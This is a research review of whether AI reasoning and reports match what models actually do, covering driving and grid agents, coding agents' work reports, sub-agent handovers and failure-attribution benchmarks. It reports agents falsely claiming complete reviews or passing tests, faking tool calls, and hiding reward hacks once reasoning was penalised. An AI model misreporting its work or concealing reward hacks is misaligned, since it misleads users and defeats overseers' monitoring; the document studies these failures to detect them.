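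Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, argue that a faithful explanation must match the model's action, but that a match doesn't prove the explanation is faithful. Suppose a driving model writes that it will change lanes because a fallen tree blocks the road and the next lane is clear, and then changes lanes. If the explanation is faithful, the car should stay in its lane when researchers remove the tree from the image. Likewise, if they replace "keep lane" with "turn right" in the reasoning, the car should turn right. A model could fail both tests and still produce text that matched its driving in every ordinary scene, as the robot arm's waypoints may have matched its movements.

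The "not sufficient" half of the argument is hard to dispute. The other half needs some care when researchers judge agreement by outcomes, as Wu and colleagues do, because a mismatch can come from poor control as well as from an ignored plan. A robot that reaches for the soup and knocks over the cream cheese may still have been following its plan.

Foutter and colleagues also examined whether better driving comes with better reasoning. An annotator compared 200 responses from a model in the Alpamayo family before and after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. The driving paths often improved even when the reasoning stayed much the same or got worse.

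They then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to check the links between the scene, the model's description of it, its justification, its chosen manoeuvre and the final path. They used the critic's verdicts as a reward when training another driving model. On scenes from Germany, 61.4% of that model's responses passed every check, as judged by Google's Gemini, compared with 43.4% for a model trained only to plan accurate paths. The model trained with the critic had a path error about 4% higher.

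The researchers also used an image editor to add hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, to 66 scenes. The model trained with Pinocchio responded correctly in both its text and its planned path 7.6% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. The paper describes this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but the difference is between about five scenes and three. In one edited scene, the model trained only on path accuracy wrote that it should slow down for a cyclist and then planned to speed up.

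### A language agent that follows its own text

The results look very different when the same language model both writes the reasoning and chooses the action. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, in a small grid drawn with text characters. The model had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At each step it received the whole grid, wrote out its reasoning and chose to move left, right, up or down.

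In one experiment, the researchers paired the grid from one decision with the start of the reasoning from another, which had ended in a different move, and made the model choose immediately. The model mostly followed the transplanted reasoning rather than the grid. On average, it gave a probability of 60% to 67% to the move from that reasoning and only 13% to 17% to the move it had originally made on that grid.

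In another, they added a single sentence claiming that the model's second choice was the right move. How often this worked depended on how strongly the model already favoured the move it would eventually make:

| Probability of the eventual move before the added sentence | Share of cases in which the model switched |
|---|---|
| Below 70% | 100% |
| 70% to 85% | 92.5% |
| 85% to 95% | 90.0% |
| 95% or more | 62.5% |

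A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered.

This shows that text can control the choice, but not that the model's usual reasoning fully explains how it chooses. The added sentence stated outright which move was correct, which ordinary reasoning seldom does. The model's preference also typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. Where the researchers could find a sentence announcing the choice, the preference had nearly always settled before it, typically 523 tokens earlier. Someone reading the text in between might think the model was still weighing its options.

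The study's title refers to a different mismatch, between the information available to the model and its move. The researchers trained small classifiers on the model's internal numbers to estimate where it was on the grid and whether it had the key. They also inferred from its past moves how much it valued each position. The belief-action gap is the value the model gives up by making its actual move instead of the best one given these estimated beliefs and values.

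The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to move without reasoning and 0.268 when it reasoned first. Reasoning seems to have helped the model act on information it already had, rather than giving it a clearer picture of where it was. On positions the classifiers hadn't seen in training, they identified the exact cell 34.8% of the time before the reasoning and only 13.1% after it. In three cases the researchers describe, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked separately, that the way was blocked. So a model's correct statement about its situation doesn't guarantee that the statement guided its move.

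These are estimates, and different classifiers might give different gaps. The study also covers only one model and one grid layout. It forced the model to choose partway through its reasoning, so the model had no chance to correct a planted sentence later.

Architecture probably explains part of the contrast with the robots and cars. The language agent writes its move as more text, using the same network that wrote the reasoning, while the robot's movements and the Alpamayo paths come from a generator with its own access to the images. But gpt-oss-20b could also have bypassed its reasoning by reading the answer off the grid in its prompt. The task may also matter, since finding a key and a door takes several steps of planning, whereas a reasonable path down a road may follow almost directly from the images. None of these experiments separates the effect of architecture from the effect of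 the task.

For image products, it matters what the image model receives besides the rewritten prompt. In Chu and colleagues' test with printed questions, the prompt determined the answer in the picture. But if the user of a chat product also uploads a photo, the image model has a second source of information. It could copy a detail from the photo that the prompt also mentions, and the prompt would look like the cause.

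### Penalties that change the text but not the behaviour

Training can also weaken the connection between reasoning and action within a single model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives the example of a small training run in which a penalty for reward hacks also applied to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacks are shortcuts that earn a model a high score without it doing the task properly.

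During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone monitoring the text alone would have seen what looked like a large improvement. But solution features that Google associates with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of reward hacks the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a similar run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the silence. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not carry over to Gemini 4 Argon or to other companies' models. It also used one model that both reasoned and acted, rather than a planner instructing a separate model to act.

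The same risk applies to training that rewards agreement between words and actions, as Foutter and colleagues' method does. A driving model can earn that reward by braking when it has written that it will brake, or by no longer writing that it will brake when it isn't going to. Either change makes the text match the path, but only the first makes the car follow its reasoning. Researchers could check which change occurred by overwriting the reasoning after training and seeing whether the path changes.

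## Studies comparing agents' reports with their execution logs

After an agent finishes a task, researchers can compare its report with the log that the surrounding software recorded. Most of this research concerns coding agents, which are language models that read and edit a developer's files and run commands, often while the developer does something else. The developer then receives a short message about what the agent did and may read little else before accepting the result.

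### Plan, log and report

A coding agent leaves three records. The stated plan is the agent's description of what it intends to do, in prose or as a task list. The execution log lists its tool calls, such as opening a file or running a test. The final report is its closing message to the user.

The model writes the plan and the report, but the surrounding software keeps the log, so the log can contradict both.

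The model still influences what the log contains, because it chooses the commands. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran a code checker, kept only the lines of output containing the word "Checked", and reported "All clean." The log correctly recorded the filtered output, but that output showed only that the check had run, not whether it had found errors. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on a family of open models, describes an agent that often wrote test scripts that reported success without running any real tests.

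Agents can also tamper with the record if the software lets them. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) cites an investigation by the evaluation group METR into an incident in which OpenAI agents hacked the company Hugging Face. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

### How much a report leaves out

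*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) is the largest comparison of all three records. It uses SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions that developers recorded while working in their own repositories. The collection contains 5,851 sessions and 355,942 tool calls, and 83% of the sessions used Anthropic's Claude Code.

For the 5,115 sessions with a usable log and report, the researchers matched each claim in the report to at most one entry in the log. Omission is the share of entries left without a match:

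omission = 1 − (log entries that a claim refers to) / (all log entries)

Suppose an agent reads four files, edits two, runs the tests three times and saves the change, ten actions in all. It reports, "I fixed the date parser and ran the tests." One claim matches an edit and the other matches a test run, so omission, the share of actions the report leaves out, is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, although both claims are true. If the agent falsely adds, "I also updated the documentation," the new claim matches no action and omission stays at 0.8. An honest short report and a dishonest one can therefore get the same score.

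Mean omission was 0.906, so reports mentioned about one action in eleven on average. Much of this omission comes from sessions being far longer than reports. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims. Each claim counts for only one action, so four claims about 59 actions can't bring omission below 0.93. A sentence such as "I read all twelve configuration files" would get credit for one file.

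The researchers also gave a model only the report and asked it to list the kinds of action the report implied. Its lists scored 0.20 on average against the real logs, where 1 is a perfect match. This measure, too, penalises short reports, because the model was told not to pad its list.

Omission is a very weak sign of bad work. The omission rate was about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. Agents seem to write short reports routinely, whether or not the work goes well.

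### Reports that drift back towards the plan

Agents often depart from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with a log and an extractable plan, an average of 27.7% of the planned steps had no counterpart in the log. This isn't necessarily a fault, since an agent may change its approach after learning something from the first file it opens. Developers were also no more likely to correct an agent later if it had departed from its plan.

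Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured whether an agent's report is closer to its plan or its log when the two differ. They reduced the plan, log and report to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then subtracted the share of the report's sequence found in the log from the share found in the plan, so a positive score means the report is closer to the plan. Suppose an agent plans to read, write and run the tests, but instead reads, writes and writes again. If it reports one write and one test run, both steps appear in the plan but only the write appears in the log, so the score is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

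The median across 2,327 sessions was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But reports tended to favour the plan more as the work departed further from it (rank correlation 0.55), and where the departure was greatest, they typically resembled the abandoned plan more than the actual work.

Some of this correlation comes from how the researchers built the measures. If the log contains every planned step in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The result can therefore be positive only when the agent departs from its plan. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the three sequences, which changed the estimate very little, but the adjustment doesn't remove this constraint. The drift may well be real, but the correlation probably overstates it.

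If this effect is real, a developer who checks a report against the plan could be reassured for the wrong reason, because the model wrote both and may have repeated the plan in the report.

### Finding false claims in real sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tried to measure how many claims were false. Simple rules could match a claim that named a file or command, and a language model judged most of the others. They checked 99 of the model's verdicts by hand. The model had found support in the log for 67% of those claims, and the human reader for only 36%. Agreement between the two beyond chance was 0.185, where 1 is perfect agreement, which is far too low to rely on.

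The judge's figure for unsupported claims across all sessions was 35.3%. Because the judge was lenient, the researchers treat this as a lower bound and draw no conclusion from it. The hand-coded figure of 36% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary reports, because they chose the 99 claims to cover each kind of verdict. Their examples are still informative. In one, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running any of them.

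Yang and colleagues had people annotate a sample of 435 work reports from SWE-chat, one per session. One researcher compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and more than one in 100 of those. They counted a claim as unfaithful if it contradicted the evidence or went beyond it, so the share of reports with a proven falsehood may be lower. Some claims couldn't be settled from the records, so the true share of reports with unfaithful claims could be higher.

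This is the best available estimate for ordinary work, but it comes from the same collection of sessions as the omission figure, so the two studies don't confirm each other independently. The developers in SWE-chat chose to record their sessions and worked in public repositories, so reports inside a large company might be better or worse.

Yang and colleagues used a different sample to study what kinds of claims go wrong. In each case, a user had challenged a claim and the agent had then admitted the problem. Of the 339 claims they could classify, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved, 13.3% misreported an observation, 12.4% gave a faulty technical explanation, and 8.3% credited work or evidence to the wrong thing. Some claims fell into more than one group. These shares may not hold for claims that nobody challenged, because users are probably more likely to notice a failed fix than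 a wrong explanation of why a fix works.

Many of these reports described real work. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." It had pushed to the wrong repository, so the pull request the user cared about hadn't changed. An evaluator who checked only for passing tests would have missed the error. Dealing with a challenged claim took a median of three further messages from the user and about five and a half minutes of recorded agent time, though some cases took far longer.

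### A test with unread files

What an agent should have done can be hard to establish from field data. Smyth and colleagues avoided this problem in September 2026 by giving agents sets of files to review, which made it possible to check from the tool calls which files the agents had read. The five tasks included auditing a billing service for security problems and vetting 240 mathematical proofs. Every set fitted within each proprietary model's context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once), and the prompts did not pressure the agents to mislead anyone.

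The researchers counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the agent. By this generous standard, agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. They then sorted the reports on those incomplete reviews:

| What the report said about coverage | Share of incomplete reviews |
|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a complete review | 52.8% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 27.5% |
| Admitted that the review was incomplete | 19.6% |

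Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Their combined rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna, and more capable models within a family were no more honest about gaps. In the most extreme example, Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs and reported reading all of them in full. GPT-5.6-terra truthfully reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service, but omitted that it had not opened 85 of them.

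Agents that did not open every file missed more of the defects that the researchers had planted. Agents that opened every file missed 32.4%, those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, and those that admitted a gap missed 76.8%. Users in the last case at least knew that the review was incomplete.

A model that opened a file could still misreport what it said. When the researchers gave a model a single faulty proof, in some runs it restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. A log would show that the model had read the file, but not that its report described a different argument.

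Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that sound complete, because graders often can't tell finished work from a convincing summary. Their experiment didn't test this. Anthropic reported in its September 2026 system card that its newer model, Mythos 5.1, is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task. The experiment did not include that model, so the percentages may already be out of date for the newest systems.

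The researchers also made the tasks deliberately demanding. They developed them by testing them on Claude Opus, and simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so a developer who asks for a change to one file shouldn't expect a misleading report 80% of the time. The researchers had a language model classify the reports, repeating each classification eight times, and the results were unanimous for 91.1% of runs. This shows that the model was consistent, but doesn't establish that people would agree with it. Classification was easier than in the SWE-chat study, however, because the model received a list of the unread files.

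### What users complain about

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find 4,367 that described an agent failing to carry out a task as the user expected. These posts described 6,623 separate failures, and in 10.3% of the failures the agent had reported actions it never took. Complaints about agents that kept running without making progress were more common, at 15.4%.

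None of these figures is a failure rate, because people choose what to post. In a follow-up survey of 73 experienced users, the researchers described each kind of failure and asked whether participants had experienced it. The ranking on Reddit barely correlated with the ranking in the survey (0.03). For example, 13 of the 16 people asked about excessive flattery had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure on their own.

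Counts based on user complaints are probably especially likely to miss false reports, because users can complain only about the ones they catch. Survey participants rated false reports among the failures that are both serious and hard to notice.

The studies therefore answer different questions, and their percentages shouldn't be averaged or ranked:

| Study | Kind of evidence | What the percentage describes | Result |
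|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich | Field data | Actions that the report does not refer to | 90.6% |
| Yang and colleagues, sampled reports | Field data | Reports with at least one unfaithful claim | 37.2% |
| Yang and colleagues, challenged claims | Field data, only problems that users caught | Unfaithful claims that overstate success | 69.3% |
| Smyth and colleagues | Controlled test | Incomplete reviews with a misleading report | 80.4% |
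| Mittal and colleagues | Self-selected complaints | Reported failures that involve invented actions | 10.3% |

### When one model reports the work of others

In most of this evidence, the same model did the work and wrote the report. Many agents now also hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which are models that complete their part and report back. *K2-Horizon* describes an arrangement in which the sub-agent starts in a fresh session and returns a final report, and the coordinating model checks that report and decides whether to use it. The report the user reads is then based partly on sub-agents' reports.

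Nobody seems to have traced claims from a sub-agent's log, through its summary, to the coordinator's final message and counted what changed at each step. Yang and colleagues list the question as future work. The closest evidence is a second experiment by Smyth and colleagues, who ran six models 1,200 times on the same review tasks. They required sub-agents in half the runs and prohibited them in the other half.

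| Result | Sub-agents prohibited | Sub-agents required |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of files read at least in part | 86.9% | 97.3% |
| Planted defects reported | 49.9% | 69.6% |
| Incomplete reviews | 342 of 600 | 195 of 600 |
| Misleading reports among incomplete reviews | 80.7% | 93.8% |
| Misleading reports among all reviews | 46.0% | 30.5% |

The last row, calculated from the paper's counts, matters most to a user choosing between the two arrangements. Sub-agents made a misleading report less likely overall because they left fewer reviews incomplete. But when a review was incomplete, coordinators were less likely to tell the user. They admitted the gap in 12 of 195 cases, compared with 66 of 342 for agents working alone.

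One possible reason is that a coordinator can't disclose a gap it has no information about. This fits the figures for incomplete reviews, where explicit false claims of full coverage fell from 60.5% to 50.3% when sub-agents were required, while undisclosed gaps rose from about 20% to about 44%. But the reviews that stayed incomplete despite the extra help may also have differed from the others, for example by involving harder tasks.

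The experiment can't show whether a sub-agent skipped a file without saying so, or reported the gap and the coordinator left it out. The researchers pooled the files read by the coordinator and its sub-agents, and did not measure what each message between them omitted. The difference matters for responsibility. When a single agent falsely claims to have read everything, the evidence against the claim is in its own context. A coordinator may have accurately relayed a sub-agent's false claim and failed only to check it.

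That failure occurs in current products. Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Opus 5, as quoted by Smyth and colleagues, that the model "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". In one infrastructure review, however, Claude Fable 5 told the user which parts it had read itself and which it had delegated, so the user could tell which statements were second-hand. It also reported that it had independently verified the sub-agent's main findings.

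### What changes in a handover

Information can change on its way to the coordinator even when little of it is lost. In one of Yang and colleagues' cases, an app played no sound, and a delegated assessment suggested that one audio component might not be receiving a signal. The final report dropped that uncertainty and stated as fact that the component's output "doesn't carry audio data", although nothing in the records had isolated the component as the cause.

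The same thing can happen to instructions passed down to a sub-agent. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a company that had moved its logs to a vendor's second server cluster after the first stopped accepting data. When the second cluster began losing some logs, an engineer asked the coordinating model to have a sub-agent fix the problem. When MiniMax-M2.7 was the coordinator, it told its sub-agent to switch back to the first cluster, as if someone had already chosen that fix. MiniMax-M3 instead told its sub-agent that the first cluster was closed and that no documented alternative existed. If switching back went wrong, the log would show the sub-agent making the change, but the mistake would be in MiniMax-M2.7's instruction.

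An omitted detail can be just as damaging. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can build AI agents, a coordinator didn't give a sub-agent the name of the field that would hold an uploaded contract. The sub-agent's code looked for the file under three other names, so the finished program never loaded the contract it was supposed to review. The sub-agent could see only what the coordinator wrote to it, so it could have truthfully reported that it had completed the assignment.

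*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) measures this kind of loss by rewording a fixed restriction, such as a required approval, before the next agent role receives it. A separate model judged that information had been lost in 28.3% of 120 cases when the handover put a deadline ahead of the restriction, and in the same share when the handover left the unresolved approval to a later role. That model found no loss when the next role received the original restriction directly. The researchers chose these rewordings, so the figures show how much damage a bad handover can do, not how often agents write one.

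Sending the evidence with the summary appears to help. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), sub-agents send the coordinator a description of their progress, a request and the tool results that support them. Removing any of the three lowered the success rate, and removing the tool results lowered it most. The experiment measured task success rather than the accuracy of the final report, but a coordinator with the tool results can at least check the sub-agent's claims against them. Some developers are also building tools that check claims against the log before anyone receives the report.

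### How far the single-model results carry over

The results for single agents should apply fairly well to the first step, in which a sub-agent describes its work to the coordinator, because the model is still reporting what it did itself. However, it may write differently for another model than for a person.

Omission should then get worse at the second step. Suppose three sub-agents each perform 60 actions and report six, and the coordinator includes six of those 18 in its final report. That report covers 6 of 180 actions, an omission of 0.97. Unless the coordinator reads the logs or inspects the work itself, it has no basis for adding back what the summaries left out.

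False claims are harder to predict. A coordinator can catch a sub-agent's mistake by opening the file or rerunning the test, which a single agent has less reason to do after declaring its own work finished. If the coordinator doesn't check, the claim becomes a premise for later work, as *PCM* (2026) warns in its proposal for verifiable messages between agents. Multiplying the 37% rate from SWE-chat by the number of handovers therefore wouldn't give a sound estimate of how often a coordinator's report will be wrong.

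The drift towards the plan may also affect the coordinator's final report. The coordinator wrote the assignments, so where a sub-agent's summary is vague, the report may describe what the coordinator asked for instead of what the sub-agent did. Nobody seems to have tested this.

These results apply least to image products, because an image model returns only a picture, with no account of its work for the chat model to shorten or overstate.

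## Tracing a failure to one component: causal theory and benchmark tests

A log can record that a rewriter changed a prompt and that a filter passed the picture, but deciding which of them caused a failure also requires a rule for what counts as a cause. The simplest rule is the but-for test, which is also fundamental in law. Under this test, an event is a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. The test is counterfactual because it compares what happened with what would have happened without the event.

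The but-for test fails when there are more causes than the outcome needed. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2018; first published 2004) gives the example of a candidate who wins by 11 votes to 0. The candidate would still have won if any one voter had switched sides, so no single vote passes the test. In a 6–5 win, each of the six winning votes passes.

In another of their examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it a moment later. Because the bottle would have broken anyway, Suzy's throw was not a cause by the but-for test, which seems plainly wrong.

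Chockler and Halpern build on a broader definition that Halpern developed with the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Roughly, an event is a cause if the outcome would have depended on it after some change to the other circumstances. In the 11–0 election, if five other voters had switched, the result would have been 6–5 and each remaining vote would have mattered. The number of changes gives a score:

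degree of responsibility = 1 / (1 + k)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this event makes the difference. In the 6–5 election, k is 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, k is 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. An event that isn't a cause has a degree of 0.

The score also depends on how much detail the analyst includes. If the analyst records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, Suzy and Billy each have a degree of 1/2. If the analyst also records whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. Similarly, if two gates would each have blocked a request, the analyst needs to know which gate acted first.

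### A bad picture from three components

Suppose a children's picture service receives a request for a knight after a battle and returns a knight covered in blood. The prompt rewriter added blood to the prompt, the image model generated it, and the output filter approved the picture.

In one version of the story, all three errors were necessary to produce the bad picture. The image model paints blood only when the prompt mentions it, a more cautious image model would have left it out, and a better filter would have blocked the picture. Correcting any one component would have prevented the bad picture, so k is 0 for each and all three have a degree of responsibility of 1.

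In another version, the image model adds blood to pictures of knights whether or not anyone asks for it, and the rewriter's wording would have made even a cautious image model add it. Correcting only the rewriter now changes nothing. The rewriter makes a difference only once someone has also corrected the image model, so its k is 1 and its degree is 1/2. The same is true of the image model. The filter could still have stopped the picture by itself, so its degree stays at 1.

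The degrees add up to 3 in the first version and 2 in the second. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) notes that they do not have to add up to 1. Each degree measures how close one component came to being decisive, so a court couldn't use the degrees directly as shares of damages. If it did, three companies in the first version would each owe the full amount.

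Shapley values, which come from game theory, do add up to 1 here. The calculation starts with every component working correctly and introduces the errors one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, exactly one error turns the good picture into a bad one. A component's Shapley value is the share of orders in which its error does this. In the second version, the filter's error does it in four of the six possible orders, whenever it comes second or third, and the other two components' errors do it in one order each.

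| Component | Degree when all three errors were needed | Shapley value | Degree when the rewriter or image model was enough | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriter | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Image model | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Filter | 1 | 1/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Total | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Shapley values are easier to turn into shares of a bill, but the shares aren't necessarily fair, because they depend on how finely someone divides the system. Suppose the service in the first version had two filters, either of which could have blocked the picture, and both passed it. Each of the four components would then get 1/4, and the filters' joint share would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, even though adding a second filter was a sensible precaution.

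Neither measure depends on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate measure, the degree of blame, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected before acting, given its beliefs. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has live bullets, and none of them knows who. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

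Chockler and Halpern add that blame may depend on what a person should have believed, as when a doctor should have known about a well-documented side effect. A company that never tested its image model on knights might therefore have a low degree of blame judged by what it actually believed, but a high degree judged by what it would have believed after testing.

### How much the definition changes the score

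Assigning responsibility becomes harder when components react to each other. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a bodyguard who puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. Under a later version of Halpern and Pearl's definition, the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death, because the victim would have lived if both the antidote and the poison had gone into the wine. But if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that accounts for the information each agent acted on.

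They measured how much such corrections matter in a card game in which two teammates bid against two opponents. They simulated 250 games and, for those the teammates failed to win, calculated each teammate's responsibility with the existing definitions and again after correcting the list of causes. The largest combined change in the two teammates' scores in any game ranged from 50% to 112%, depending on the scoring method. (Each player's own score can run from 0 to 100%.) These maximums don't show how much the scores usually change.

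Chockler and Halpern's formula can also assign less responsibility for worse behaviour. An assassin who poisons the water and would not have tried again has a degree of responsibility of 1, but one who would have poisoned it later if the first attempt hadn't happened has a degree of 1/2. Triantafyllou and colleagues' scoring removes this reduction when the same agent makes both errors. The reduction would remain in the second version of the knight story, where different components make the errors and each error halves the other component's degree.

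### Two definitions of the decisive error

Developers deciding what to repair usually want a single answer, so failure-attribution benchmarks consist of failed runs in which someone has attributed the decisive error to one agent and one step. Researchers define that error in two ways.

The best-known benchmark, Who&When, comes from *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025). It defines the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would turn the failure into a success if the run continued from there. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) state this definition formally in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*.

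*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. Suppose a research agent invents a date at step 3, a fact-checking agent approves it at step 5, and the final answer is wrong. Correcting the date would have made the answer right, so the decisive error is at step 3 under the Who&When definition. But the run could still have succeeded until the checker missed the mistake, so the error is at step 5 under Chen and colleagues' definition.

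When all three errors were needed to produce the bloody knight, the decisive error is the rewriter's under one definition and the filter's under the other, though both components have the same degree of responsibility. If different companies supplied the two components, the choice of definition would determine which company's error counted as decisive.

Inevitability is also hard to apply strictly. Chen and colleagues' formal definition requires every feasible continuation of the run to fail, but a language model's output varies, so a lucky correction may remain possible until the end. Their labellers therefore also considered which component was supposed to catch a mistake. They first worked independently, and their agreement was 0.72 on the responsible agent and 0.64 on the step, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. They then settled the uncertain cases together.

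The Who&When definition gives no answer if no single correction would have made the run succeed. For such cases, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce the failure most. In one of its examples, three agents had to find the missing character in a computer program. The right answer was a backtick, but they answered "k". At step 8 one agent retrieved incomplete information about the programming language, at step 9 the coordinator passed it on, and at step 12 another agent made up a solution. A language model estimated that correcting step 8 or step 9 wouldn't fully solve the problem, and the method chose step 12. It didn't rerun the task with the corrections.

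*Beyond Individual Intelligence* (Qi, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, suggests extending the single answer to several agents, several steps or a chain of causes when causes interact. That would suit these cases better but make the answers harder to score.

### What the benchmarks found

Who&When contains 184 failed runs, 126 from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a team that people designed. The 2025 paper tested three ways of using a language model to find the error. The model read the whole log at once, read it step by step until it found an error, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the error.

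Chen and colleagues report that models reading the whole log named the right agent between 51.1% and 54.3% of the time, but the right step only 12.5% to 13.5% of the time. Liao and colleagues compared the three methods without giving the models the correct answer to the task. On the automatically assembled teams, the best method found the right step 17.8% of the time, less than the 19.1% expected from choosing at random.

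Naming the agent is easier than naming the step because an agent usually acts many times in one run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent.

Scores had improved considerably by autumn 2026. Liao and colleagues' method starts at the final failure and works backwards through the information each step used. It then works forwards to see where errors entered, spread or disappeared, and separately looks for agents stuck in a loop. This leaves at most four candidates, and a language model judges whether repairing each one would have saved the run. Without tracing how errors spread, the method's accuracy at finding the right step on the human-designed team fell from 32.8% to 1.7%.

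In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a specialised model to recognise faulty agents and steps. The model scored highest, but on a different benchmark, TracerTraj. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general language model, found the right step in 32.7% of the same cases when the researchers simply asked it.

| Method | Benchmark | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, human-designed team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
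| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Wang and colleagues, best of six models | Who&When, human-designed team | Not measured | 24.1% |
| Wang and colleagues, best of six models | Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Not measured | 53.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, with reruns | TraceElephant | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% | 63.3% |

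The rows aren't a ranking, because the methods of Wang and colleagues and Chen and colleagues received the correct answer to each task, while Liao and colleagues' method did not. Small differences on Who&When also mean little. On the human-designed team, Liao and colleagues' method beat the previous best by 3.45 percentage points, which is two runs out of 58.

None of these tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better. On Who&When, the best methods missed the right step in nearly half of the easier runs and about two-thirds of the harder ones. Such methods may help a developer decide where to look first, but they are far too unreliable to settle which company's component caused a particular user's loss.

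### What fuller records add

Who&When's logs record what each agent wrote, but not everything it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that in at least 21% of Who&When's cases, developers could not reliably identify the error from such logs. Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failures from three systems and also records each component's instructions, tools and full input, as well as each system's design.

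| What the method could read | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Everything except the inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Everything except the information about the system | 57% | 23% |
| The full record | 66% | 30% |

The paper reports that the full record improved the rate of finding the right step by 76%. This is a relative increase, equal to finding the right step in about 13 more cases out of every 100.

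A component's input helps trace a failure because it shows whether the component made a mistake or never received what it needed. In the earlier case of the contract-reviewing program, the sub-agent's input shows that the coordinator had never given it the right name for the uploaded file. Anyone reading only the sub-agent's output would blame the sub-agent.

Early mistakes remain hard to find even with full records. In Magentic-One, one of the three systems, the method found the right step in 52% of cases when the error came in the last third of the run, but only 8% when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may look reasonable until later work based on it fails. Most of Magentic-One's decisive errors came early, where the method was least accurate.

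### Replacing one component at a time

Anyone who can run the system again can test a suspected cause. For the bloody knight, a tester could bypass the rewriter and send the user's original words to the image model. The tester could then give the rewritten prompt to a different image model, and run the finished picture through a different filter. If the blood disappears when only one component has changed, that component made a difference. Chu and colleagues did this when they switched off Alibaba's rewriter and changed nothing else.

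Chen and colleagues also reran failed tasks from suspected steps to see what would have happened. This raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% in identifying the step at fault and from 65.9% to 66.7% in identifying the agent. The gains were small, but the reruns mostly tested one step at a time and could help only if the right step was already among those suspected.

Researchers can also run this test in reverse. Who&When Pro, a benchmark described in *ReCast* (2026), starts with successful runs, inserts one error into each, and keeps only the runs that then fail. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause. But this selection means that every inserted error passes the but-for test, so the benchmark can't measure how well a method handles failures that either of two errors would have caused on its own.

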